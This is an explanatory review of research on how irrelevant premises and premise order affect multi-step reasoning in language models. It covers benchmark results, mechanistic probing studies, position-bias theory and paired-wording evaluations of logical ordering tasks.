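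### Accuracy with one to fifteen distractors

The researchers tested six models without built-in reasoning on problems that needed two to five steps and had 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. The prompt included five worked examples. It also described how the quantities in the problem were related, which should have made the relevant facts easier to select.

On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. These drops are far too large to be due to chance. Step accuracy includes arithmetic errors, so the drops don't measure premise selection alone. But path accuracy, which the paper shows only in a graph, also declines, so the models did get worse at selecting premises.

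The scoring also makes small weaknesses look large, because one mistake makes the whole solution wrong. If each of the five steps succeeded or failed independently, Grok-3-Beta's scores would mean it got about 84% of steps right with one distractor and 72% with fifteen, while GPT-4.1 fell from about 76% to 46%.

Answer accuracy fell less, and in the graph all six models stay above 20%, the score expected from guessing among the five possible remainders. GPT-4.1 therefore reached the right answer in many more five-step problems than the 2% it solved without a mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher answer scores to the strict solution format the models learned from the examples. The format explains why the program could find an answer in the text, but not why the answer was right. Some solutions probably included an unneeded quantity and still reached the correct number, as the third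 one in the table did.

### Do distractors do more harm in longer solutions?

Yang and colleagues summarise the effect of adding distractors with a power law:

error rate ∝ *m*^δ

Here *m* is the number of distractors, and δ describes how fast errors increase with *m*. Doubling *m* multiplies the error rate by 2^δ. For Grok-3-Beta, the researchers report a δ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. Doubling the distractors would then increase errors by 8% on two-step problems and 40% on five-step problems. Going from 1 distractor to 15 would multiply errors by 1.3 and 3.8, respectively. They conclude that distractors do more harm when a solution has more steps.

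But the δ of 0.49 for five-step problems doesn't fit the accuracies in the same paper. Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, which is 1.4 times as high, not 3.8 times. A rise of that size gives a δ of about 0.13, close to the value for two-step problems. A δ of 0.49 is also impossible here, because it would push an error rate that starts at 57% past 100% with four distractors. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers fitted the rule, so it's unclear where the mistake lies.

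The graph shows steeper drops in accuracy for some longer problems, but this can happen even if distractors make errors equally more likely at every step. Suppose they reduce the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%. Accuracy then falls from 90% to 81% on two-step problems and from 77% to 59% on five-step problems. The second drop is twice as large because there are more steps to get wrong.

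Aoki and colleagues believe that models select relevant facts less well when they are far from the answer. GSM-DC also can't test this idea, because it scores whole solutions and its paper doesn't report where in a solution the mistakes occur.

### More distractors or more similar ones?

The GSM-DC results don't show whether the number of distractors matters by itself, because adding distractors also makes the problem longer and adds sentences that resemble the needed ones. One sample problem in the paper asks how many Zion Markets Science Park has. Only 2 of its 16 premises are needed, and 10 of the 14 distractors mention Science Park or a Zion Market.

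In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) varied the number of irrelevant rules without making them resemble the needed ones. Each puzzle contains a chain of four needed rules, such as "If A, then B", among 1 to 128 distracting rules about unrelated things, and all the names are random strings. Most of the 16 open models tested, nine of them reasoning models, did well. The reasoning models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B made no mistakes with 128 distracting rules. The weakest results included 80% for three small models with 128 distracting rules and 65% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 64.

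However, the correct answer was always "True", so a model could have scored 100% by ignoring the puzzle and answering "True" every time. In another part of the study, the researchers added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven models without built-in reasoning almost never gave that answer and usually answered "True" again, so their high scores with 128 distractors are weak evidence that they found the right rules. Gpt-oss-20b answered "Indeterminate" in 72.5% of the contradictory puzzles, so its perfect score is stronger evidence. Each condition had only 20 puzzles, though.

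Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, used distracting rules that do resemble the needed ones. A needed rule might be that students who have passed the exam and taken the final course can graduate. To make a distractor, their program can replace one part of such a rule with something new, or write a new rule about one of its parts. Models had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. These are the results for six of the setups they tested, each with 576 problems per column:

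| Correct answers | No distracting rules | 20 distracting rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning | 97% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 88% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 86% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68% | 55% |

When allowed to reason, GPT-5.4 made about ten more mistakes with 20 distracting rules, so few that chance may explain part of the increase. The other models lost between 9 and 26 points. A further test indicated that the longer text wasn't the main cause.

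These studies suggest that similar distractors do more harm than unrelated ones, since 20 similar rules hurt Qwen3-32B more than 128 unrelated rules hurt most of the much smaller models. But Zheng and colleagues' puzzles were also harder, with chains of 5 to 20 steps. A clean test would use the same puzzles and vary the number of distractors separately from how similar they are to the needed facts.

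### When longer reasoning makes distraction worse

Turning on reasoning reduced GPT-5.4's losses from 13 points to less than 2. In Al Nazi and colleagues' study of Bangla school problems, reasoning models also handled distractors better than standard models, but they used about five times as many tokens.

More reasoning doesn't always help, though. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial questions surrounded by complicated distractions. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with one to five statements about probabilities, and end by asking how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2, and the models were almost always right when they used little or no reasoning.

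The researchers first asked the models for different amounts of reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3's improved with longer reasoning.

The researchers also ran the models without setting the amount of reasoning, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shorter answers to 30% for the longest. This is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes than a test that sets the amount of reasoning, because a model that is already confused may write more. When the researchers did set the amount, Opus 4 showed the same decline but DeepSeek-R1 didn't, so the evidence that longer reasoning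 lowers accuracy is stronger for Opus 4.

The models' reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractions. It seemed to draw on all the information in the prompt, an approach that suits most school problems. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on GSM-IC or on ordinary school problems, so the effect may depend on a mismatch between an easy question and a prompt that looks difficult.

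Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, also report that when distractors were present, accuracy fell as models wrote longer reasoning. They modified 11 existing tests by adding irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading text that resembled the question. The misleading text lowered the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% and of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a much smaller model, by 81%.

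These averages exaggerate the typical loss because the researchers used the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. The small model's score on one customer-service test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and this result accounts for much of the 81%. With an ordinary average, its loss would be about 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses also varied widely between tasks. The misleading text reduced its score from 87.3% to 37.4% on MuSiQue, the collection of linked questions, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics. When a model searches passages for an answer, it may take one from the misleading text, but it still has to work out the answer to a mathematics problem.

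*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports a similar finding for images. Reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant parts of a picture more often than the models they were built from, especially when they answered incorrectly. The link with incorrect answers suggests that some of these models also relied on the irrelevant parts they mentioned.

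### Training with distractors

Yang and colleagues tried to make a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, more resistant by training it on 30,000 GSM-DC problems with 2 to 15 steps. They compared problems without distractors, problems with few ("light"), more ("medium") or many ("hard"), and a mixture. They then tested the model on new problems, including some with 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in its training. The table shows step accuracy, with a last column for a search method that they added afterwards:

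| Training problems | 2–15 steps, no distractors | 2–15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, distractors, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82% | 36% | 13% | 16% |
| Light | 67% | 65% | 7% | 10% |
| Medium | 69% | 66% | 7% | 14% |
| Hard | 82% | 78% | 19% | 24% |
| Mixed | 78% | 73% | 15% | 19% |

The model that had never seen distractors in training lost more than half its accuracy when they appeared. Training on hard problems nearly eliminated this drop and didn't reduce accuracy on problems without distractors. It also reduced arithmetic errors. In a related comparison, the model trained without distractors made a calculation error in about 13% of the solutions that followed the right path, compared with 2% for a model trained with them.

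The results for light and medium training are harder to explain. These models did worse than the one trained without distractors, both on problems without distractors and on the longest problems with them. The light training problems with 11 or more steps contained no distractors, so it's odd that they prepared the model so poorly for long problems. The training sets may have differed in some way besides the distractors, or the results may vary a lot between training runs. The paper gives one result for each type of training, without a margin of error.

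The number of distractors that makes a problem "hard" also depends on the problem's length. A problem with a two-step solution needs at least five, but one with 11 to 15 steps needs only three. The model therefore didn't have to ignore many distractors in the longest problems.

The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems and used the same sentence patterns, so the model may have learned to recognise distractors in GSM-DC without becoming better at ignoring them elsewhere. Lee and colleagues used more varied material to train Qwen3-4B to imitate good answers to questions with distractors, drawing on sources that didn't overlap with their tests. The model's average score on questions with misleading text fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Telling the model how to handle distractors only raised the score from 24.6 to 25.0.

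Rewarding the model for correct answers worked better, raising its score to 31.5. Adding a reward for identifying the useful information in the prompt raised it further, to 33.4. This second reward trains selection more directly, but most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers.

### Scoring each step during a search

The search method in the last column of the table explores several solutions at once. The model generates several possible next steps at each point, a second model called a process reward model scores every partial solution, and the search continues only from the highest-scoring ones. For example, if the number of Alice's bananas depends on the number of Bob's oranges, the reward model should score a solution that starts with Bob's oranges higher than one that starts with Alice's apples.

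To train this second model, Yang and colleagues used a program that found the first mistake in each of many solutions. The program labelled that step and all later steps as wrong, and all earlier steps as right. The mistakes included unneeded quantities as well as arithmetic errors, so the process reward model learned to penalise both.

The search helped most on problems longer than those in training, where it added 2.6 to 6.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 4.3 points on problems of 2 to 15 steps. On the longer problems, the model with medium training improved the most, from 7.23% to 13.52%. The best combination was hard training with search, which solved 24% of them.

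Searching also gives the model more attempts at each step, which could improve its results even without good scores. The researchers don't compare their search with sampling the same number of solutions and taking the most common answer, a simpler method that had already helped on GSM-IC. They also report only step accuracy for the search, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing better premises rather than catching arithmetic errors.

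## What happens inside the model

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from what models write. Researchers can also study the calculations that produce the text, which may show why a model picks one premise over another.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The list for the last token then determines what the model writes next. In the apples problem, information about Walter and Peggy has to reach that last position before the model can start on the right solution.

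To find out what these lists contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that uses them to predict something, such as whether the solution needs Walter's number. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers replace part of the model's calculation with the matching part from another problem and see whether the output changes.

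Most of this work is on small models trained on a single kind of puzzle. Researchers found the shortcuts in general models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which may work differently.

### Looking up one name, then the next

Suppose a text states that Ben is the father of Jack and Jack is the father of Luke. The sentence "Therefore, Ben is the grandfather of" should continue with "Luke". If the text also describes Sam, his son Max and his grandson Joe, a model has to choose between Luke and Joe.

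Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer from scratch on an abstract version of this task, with five such chains in every problem. For roughly the first 400 training steps, it learned only to guess among the five names at the ends of the chains. It could recognise these names because Jack appears both as a son and as a father, while Luke and Joe appear only as sons. After about 800 steps, its accuracy suddenly rose to 100%. By then each layer had its own job:

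1. The first layer attaches to each son the name of his father.
2. The second layer looks for the son whose father is Ben and finds Jack.
3. The third layer looks for the son whose father is Jack and finds Luke.

The first layer of the small model records who is whose father, and the second and third layers match names only in the right role. Plain name matching fails in the apples problem because it ignores these roles, a mistake the small model's first layer prevents. Name matching is therefore part of a correct method here, and a general model that picks Judy's mother may be using the same method without keeping track of the roles. Nobody has tested this on the models that made the mistake.

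The method needs one more layer than the chain has links. A transformer could in theory follow long chains with far fewer layers by joining links into pairs, then joining the pairs, but the small model didn't learn to do this.

Guo and colleagues then tested Llama-2-7B, a general model, on sentences about topics such as families, places and species. One distracting chain halved the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With up to five chains in the text, the right name was about as probable as each of the wrong ones. After the researchers trained the model further on 1,000 examples, each with a single distracting chain, it gave the right answer a high probability even with four distracting chains.

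This looks like a switch from guessing to looking up, but the researchers measured only Llama's output probabilities and didn't search for the three stages inside it. Other ways of looking up the answer, including the one that joins links into pairs, would also work with extra chains. Guessing also fits two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, less well. In both, the right answer became more probable as the number of distracting chains grew, whereas guessing among more names should make it less probable.

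The guessing stage doesn't explain the name effect that Aoki and colleagues found. Only Luke's chain begins with Ben, the name in the question, so a model that gives Luke and Joe the same probability isn't using that name. The problems also contained no distractor that repeats the name in the question, as Judy's mother does.

### Working backwards, one link per layer

The question names the start of the chain in the family problem but the end in the apples problem, where the written solution still has to begin at the start. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, by Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), examines a task like the apples problem. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to find paths through branching trees of 16 points. The model receives a list of links,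 a goal and a starting point, and writes the path from start to goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Drawn as a tree, the apples problem has links from Peggy to Walter, from Peggy to Judy's mother and from Walter to Judy. Once the model has written "Peggy", it would choose the next name like this:

1. The first layer stores the two ends of each link together. It also copies the goal, Judy, to the position from which the model will write the next name.
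2. The second layer finds the link that leads to Judy and retrieves Walter.
3. The third layer finds the link that leads to Walter and retrieves Peggy. The path has reached the current position, so the next name is Walter.

This is backward chaining without a written search. It has to run backwards because several links can lead away from a point but only one leads to it. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a mathematical study of the same task, gives this reason and examines whether a single-layer transformer could do the task if it first wrote down the backward path.

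Brinkmann and colleagues checked their account by replacing a layer's output with its output for a different tree. Both trees had the same point at the relevant height above the goal, so the replacement should make no difference if the layer does what they describe. For paths of up to five links, the model performed almost as well as before.

With six layers, the model can climb at most five links in this way. For longer paths, it also traces stretches from other points in the tree at the same time, stores them at positions that carry no needed information, such as commas, and joins those that overlap. If it still can't reach the goal, it looks just one step ahead and favors points that come directly after the current one and have further links, regardless of where the goal is. This guess is often right because long paths in these small trees have few side branches.

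Aoki and colleagues proposed that general models switch in a similar way, using goal-directed reasoning close to the answer and simpler cues further away. The tree model is good evidence that a transformer can work this way. But its cue is neither a repeated name nor an early position, and it is the opposite of the cue in the family problems, where the small model guessed among names with nothing after them because the answer was always at the end of a chain. Each cue suited the problems its model was trained on, so neither result predicts which cues a chatbot will use.

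Avoiding dead ends could by itself produce part of the distance effect. A model with the one-step look-ahead would reject Judy's son, the dead-end distractor two steps from the answer, without tracing any path to Judy.

The setup also made chaining easier than in ordinary text. Each point had one symbol when it started a link and another when it ended one, so the model didn't have to work out the point's role from a sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues say it remains unclear whether large language models solve such tasks in a similar way.

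### Needed quantities before the first sentence

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues used probes to find out how their small model could write the shortest solution to artificial school problems without first writing out a search. They gave the model a question followed by the name of one quantity, and trained a probe to predict whether the solution needs that quantity. The probe was right 99.8% of the time for problems with 15 operations and 94.7% of the time for problems with 23, which is more operations than any problem in the model's training had. Probes on a randomly initialised transformer did worse, which suggests the information came from the trained model and not from the probe.

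Another probe showed which quantities depend on which others, even for quantities that the solution didn't need and before the model had processed the question. This information therefore can't come from backward chaining from the question. The model seems to compute the dependencies while processing the problem and then use the question to select the relevant ones.

The probes also help explain unneeded steps. When the researchers gave each problem a new question, the model sometimes calculated quantities it didn't need, even in otherwise correct solutions. Before the model wrote its first sentence, the probe had already wrongly marked between 51% and 83% of these quantities as needed, depending on the test. Across all quantities, it was wrong at most about 10% of the time. Many of the unneeded steps therefore came from a selection error made before the model began to write.

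These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that models look only a few steps ahead. Part of the conflict comes from counting different things. A problem can require 20 calculations even if every quantity is only a few links from the question. When Ye and colleagues sorted the needed quantities by this distance, the furthest were eight links away, close to the seven steps GPT-5.4 managed when it was given examples but did not write out its reasoning.

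The rest of the difference may come from training. The small model was trained on a vast number of problems of one kind. GPT-4 was given only a few worked examples and couldn't reliably solve problems with 11 operations. Like the small model, it also calculated unneeded quantities and tried to calculate others too early. Ye and colleagues couldn't probe GPT-4, so they don't know whether its errors had the same cause.

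Their results by distance are the closest internal match to the distance effect. In a 20-layer model, probes could detect in the early layers that quantities near the question were needed, but only in deeper layers for more distant quantities. A model with too few layers should therefore miss the most distant quantities first, and these are the ones the written solution has to start with.

Depth also affected accuracy. A 20-layer model averaged 94.0% across the tests, compared with 68.6% for a four-layer model with about twice as many parameters. But the number of layers doesn't translate directly into a number of steps, because, as Ye and colleagues point out, one layer may carry out several steps, perhaps less accurately. They also note that a model needs less depth if it learns to write down the backward search, as many reasoning models can.

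### When training shuffles the premises

The order of the premises can determine what kind of method a model learns in the first place. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on chains of arithmetic such as this one:

- a = 6 + 2
- b = a − 3
- c = 4 + b

The model had to give the value of c without writing any steps. When every training problem listed the premises in the order of the solution, it solved problems of up to five steps perfectly. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, although it had never trained on problems that long.

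Lin and colleagues replaced parts of the model's calculation and found that it worked out each result in turn and passed it on to the next step. When they limited each token to drawing on its own premise, the model failed completely, but its accuracy recovered quickly once each token could also draw on the previous premise. When the premises were in a fixed order, the model didn't need to keep track of names, because the value it needed always came from the premise just before.

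A second model trained on the same problems with the premises shuffled. It got only about 40% of five-step problems right, and its mistakes followed a pattern. In the example above, a solver can find c by adding up the numbers with their printed signs: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This no longer works if the second premise is b = 3 − a, because the minus sign now applies to everything in a. The table shows how the second model did on five-step problems with different numbers of premises that subtract a letter in this way:

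| Order of the premises in the test | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the solution | 92% | 20% | 4% |
| Reversed | 90% | 10% | 4% |
| Random | 90% | 9% | 3% |

The model had apparently learned to add up the numbers instead of following the letters. Given how the researchers generated the problems, about 32% of five-step problems should contain no subtracted letter. Adding up the numbers solves these, so they probably account for most of the model's correct answers.

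General models had trouble with the same problems. When GPT-4o had to answer three-step problems directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted letters to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted letters than on three-step problems with two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also did much worse as the number of subtracted letters rose. Lin and colleagues conclude that these models use the same shortcut, but their evidence comes only from the models' answers.

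Adding up numbers regardless of their order doesn't favor early premises, and premise order in the test made little difference to either the small model or the general ones. The shortcut also can't explain why models choose distractors, because every premise in these problems is necessary. The model trained on a fixed order is more relevant to why models do better at written proofs when the premises are in proof order. If training texts usually state facts in the order readers need them, a model could learn to use facts in the order they appear. Nobody has shown that general models learned the habit this way.

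A solver that copes with any order doesn't have to ignore order internally. Tao gave 16 general models with 1 to 8 billion parameters lists of rules such as "F(3) = 7" and "G(7) = −2" and asked for the result of applying F and then G to 3. Other chains of rules served as distractors. Each of the 100 problems in a set appeared in the same 50 orders. Tao then compared the models' internal representations of the prompts before they answered:

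distinctness of orders = variation between the averages for different orders / variation between problems in the same order

The more accurate models distinguished the orders more clearly. In a rank correlation, 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The rank correlation between accuracy and distinctness was 0.86 for two-step problems with four distracting chains, 0.73 for two-step problems with seven, and 0.62 for three-step problems with four. After Tao adjusted for model size, the correlation for three-step problems fell to 0.47 and could have been due to chance.

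Representing position might help, for one reason, because a model may need it to determine how things are related. In Guo and colleagues' small model, the first layer needed position to attach each name to the right partner. But Tao's measure may reflect something more superficial, and the correlation doesn't show that representing the order improves a model's answers.

### Why the beginning of a text has more influence

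Attention lets each word draw only on itself and the words before it, so words near the start of a text are available to more words than those near the end. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the advantage of early words grows with the number of layers, regardless of what the words mean.

A text of three words is enough to see how this works. Suppose that in each layer, every word draws equally on itself and all the words before it. After one layer, the third word contains equal shares of all three. In the second layer, it again draws on all three, but the second word now already contains some of the first. The first word therefore reaches the third word both directly and through the second:

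| What the third word contains | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| After three layers, if each layer keeps 80% of the old content | 19% | 16% | 65% |

In the first three rows, each layer replaces all of a word's previous content. With enough layers, only the first word would be left. Real transformers *add* the result of attention to the existing content, which preserves the influence of recent words. In the last row, both ends of the text have more influence than the middle.

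The way a model encodes positions also tends to favor recent words. For one common method, Wu and colleagues calculated how far back the most influential word is:

distance back = number of layers / (e^*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the strength of the preference for recent words. If *m* is 0.5, the most influential word is about 18 places back in a model with 12 layers and 37 places back in one with 24. Experiments with small, attention-only networks confirmed that adding layers shifts the balance towards earlier text, even if the training data favors no position. These networks did worst on the middle of the text only when the training data favored both ends, so a model's design isn't the only cause.

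*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of each position in 256-token texts by calculating how sensitive the model's next word was to a small change in each token. It tested ten general models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Influence was often highest at the beginning and end of the text, as in the last row of the table.

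They then predicted these patterns from each model's design, including how much each layer keeps. The average error was 0.09 (0 is a perfect match), compared with 0.62 for a calculation that assumed each layer replaces everything.

These are general models, but the texts were ordinary web pages, not reasoning problems. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and performance to future work. An early word can affect what a model writes next without making it choose the premise that contains the word.

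The theory also fits poorly with the early preference that Aoki and colleagues reported. Their prompts began with four worked examples, so even the first premise of the problem came late in the text. Moving a distractor to the front of the problem put it slightly closer to the middle of the prompt, where these measurements suggest it would have less influence, if anything. Models of this kind also share one-directional attention, yet only GPT-3.5 strongly preferred early distractors when given the original examples. Differences in training are a more likely explanation for its preference.

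### Testing these explanations on general models

A few studies have looked inside larger models. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that Hou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and LLaMA, the lower layers often select the relevant statements and the higher layers carry out the reasoning steps. A model that selects statements this early may have to rely on a simple cue, such as a shared name, because it hasn't yet computed which statements the answer depends on. But probes in *Physics of Language Models* showed that selection continued into the deeper layers for distant quantities, so the two stages may overlap.

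Other studies in the survey examine how models recall facts from training. In these studies, early layers typically identify the linking person or thing, and later layers use it to find the answer. Many failures occurred because the model identified the link too late, when few layers remained. Pan and colleagues report that rerunning part of the calculation could correct such errors. A similar delay could also make long chains of stated premises harder, but recalling facts doesn't require a model to choose between sentences in a prompt.

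Of the four models Aoki and colleagues tested, only Llama 2 is open to outside researchers for this kind of study. It is a good candidate because it used the same-name distractor so often. Researchers could train a probe to detect whether Llama 2 treats Walter or Judy's mother as needed, then check whether the probe makes more errors further from the answer.

Researchers could also replace the internal representation of "Judy" in "Judy's mother" with that of another name, leaving "Judy" in the question unchanged. If Llama 2 then used the distractor less often, the match between the two names would be at least part of the cause. If nothing changed, the model might be responding to the mention of a mother, or to something else in the sentence.

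## One ordering problem in matched wordings

A matched pair shows whether a right answer survives a change that shouldn't affect it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 paper by Jize Jiang and Chengxiang Zhai, applies this idea to a very simple task. Between 4 and 1,024 people stand in a line. The premises compare each person with the next one, in shuffled order, and the question is about the two people at the ends. With four people, a problem could have these premises:

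- Omar is in front of Pia.
- Nora is in front of Omar.
- Pia is in front of Raj.

The question is whether Nora is in front of Raj, and the answer is yes. The other version asks the same question but reverses the wording of anywhere from about a fifth of the premises to all of them, so that "Nora is in front of Omar" becomes "Omar is behind Nora". It also shuffles the premises and the list of names that opens the prompt.

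Jiang and Zhai used 200 pairs at each of nine sizes, and half of the correct answers were "no". In the main test the models answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning.

### Scoring two answers together

A model can get both versions right, both wrong, or only one right. The usual scores combine these three outcomes:

- average accuracy = both right + half of one right
- agreement = both right + both wrong

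Accuracy therefore can't distinguish a steady model from an unsteady one. These two imaginary models both score 70% on each wording:

| | Both right | Both wrong | One right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Unsteady model | 40% | 0% | 60% |

GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 70.0% on the original wording and 72.0% on the reworded version, but it got both versions right in only 54.6% of the 1,800 pairs. It was right only on the original in 278 pairs and only on the reworded version in 314. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall scores look stable.

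High agreement can also be misleading, because a model that always answers "yes" gives matching answers to every pair. With eight people in the line, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both wordings in 75.3% of pairs, although its accuracy was below 60% on each wording. Jiang and Zhai therefore also calculate how much agreement a model's tendency to favor one answer would produce by itself. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, two unrelated answers will match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. After this correction, Qwen3.5-9B's average agreement was no better than chance.

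Some answers also change for no reason at all, since the models choose their words partly at random. To measure this, the researchers sent each original prompt twice:

| | Original wording right | Reworded version right | Both right | Same answer to both wordings | Same answer to a repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 85.7% | 93.7% |
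| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% | 72.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% | 67.1% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

GPT-5-mini changed about a quarter of its answers when the prompt stayed the same and a third when the wording changed, so most of its instability is random variation. For GPT-4.1, the share of changed answers rose from 3.6% with the same prompt to 12.1% with different wording, so the wording had a much larger effect relative to chance.

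As the line grew from 4 people to 1,024, GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell from 98.3% to 73.1%, and the share of pairs with both answers right fell further, from 97.0% to 56.8%.

### One premise is enough

A solver can answer these questions without working through the whole line. The person at each end has only one neighbour, so only one premise mentions that person. In the four-person problem, the only premise about Nora is "Nora is in front of Omar". Since she is at an end with somebody behind her, she must be at the front, and therefore in front of Raj. The premise "Pia is in front of Raj" is also enough on its own, since it shows in the same way that Raj is at the back.

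This works for any length. With 1,024 people, a solver can find one of the names from the question, read one premise and ignore the other 1,022. Name matching is enough here, though it finds only one of the three needed premises in the apples problem.

The paper's example prompt describes a line of eight people, with Heather at the front and Michelle at the back, but one premise puts Mark behind Donna when Donna should be behind Mark. As printed, the premises don't determine whether Heather is in front of Michelle. A solver that traced the line would find the break, while one that read only "Heather is in front of Charles" would still answer yes. The reversed premise is probably a misprint. If the program had regularly made this mistake, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 couldn't have scored over 80% on problems with every premise reworded.

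A high score therefore shows that a model can find a name in a long list and read the relation correctly, but not that it can link a thousand facts. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may have misread the one premise it used or made a mistake while tracing the whole line.

Scoring in pairs reveals only cues that differ between the two versions, so it can't reveal the shortcut, which works in both. An earlier set of puzzles had a similar problem because it listed the names in the order of the line. After training on these puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B scored 100.0% and 99.9% on the two wordings and gave the same answer to both in 99.9% of pairs. When the researchers shuffled the list of names, its accuracy fell to 62.3% and 66.1%. Even without such training, Qwen3.5-27B scored higher when the list matched the order of the line than when it didn't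 (90.5% compared with 77.3%).

In other tests too, models can sometimes get the right answer from only part of a problem. When Min and colleagues cut HotpotQA questions down to five words, starting from the question word, their model's score dropped by only 15 points, to 52.1 F1. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) aims to exclude questions that a model could answer from only part of the text.

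For ordering problems, the solution is to ask about people who are not at the ends. If Sam stood behind Raj, the question could be whether Omar is in front of Raj. Omar is behind Nora in one premise and in front of Pia in another, so neither premise settles the question. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, used this kind of question with 11 people ordered by height. They tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, at least 15 of 18 were less accurate when the two people were further apart in the order. When the models wrote out their reasoning, 18 of 19 needed more reasoning for people further apart.

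We would expect this decline in accuracy if the models follow the links one at a time, and 40 people given a similar task with pictures showed it too. Questions about the ends can't separate the effect of distance from that of text length, because the distance between the two people grows as the text gets longer.

### Reshuffling, rewording and adding premises

The main comparison changes both the order and the wording of the premises. Jiang and Zhai also tested these changes separately on their two strongest models:

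| Change to the original prompt | GPT-4.1: right | GPT-4.1: same answer | GPT-5: right | GPT-5: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt repeated) | 93.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| A quarter reworded | 92.6% | 91.3% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Half reworded | 90.3% | 89.9% | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| Three quarters reworded | 90.5% | 90.1% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
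| All reworded | 84.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% |

Reshuffling hardly affected accuracy but changed a few more individual answers than repeating the prompt did. But a model that answers from one premise shouldn't depend much on order, so this task may understate how much order matters in problems that need the whole chain.

Rewording all the premises lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. Mixing two phrasings can't be the main cause of the drop, because both models did worst when every premise used "behind". The question still used "in front of", so none of the premises shared its relation word. The drop may be another effect of lexical overlap, but the models also had the extra step of converting "behind" into "in front of".

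Accuracy depends on which premises are reworded. In one set of problems, the program reworded an unbroken run of premises starting from the back of the line, so the premise about the person at the front nearly always kept its original wording. Spreading the same number of changes randomly along the line lowered accuracy in 43 of 50 combinations of model and relation, by up to 7.7 points. This could be because models answer from the premise about the front person, or because an unbroken run is easier to read. Comparing problems where the front person's premise changed with problems where it didn't would help distinguish these explanations.

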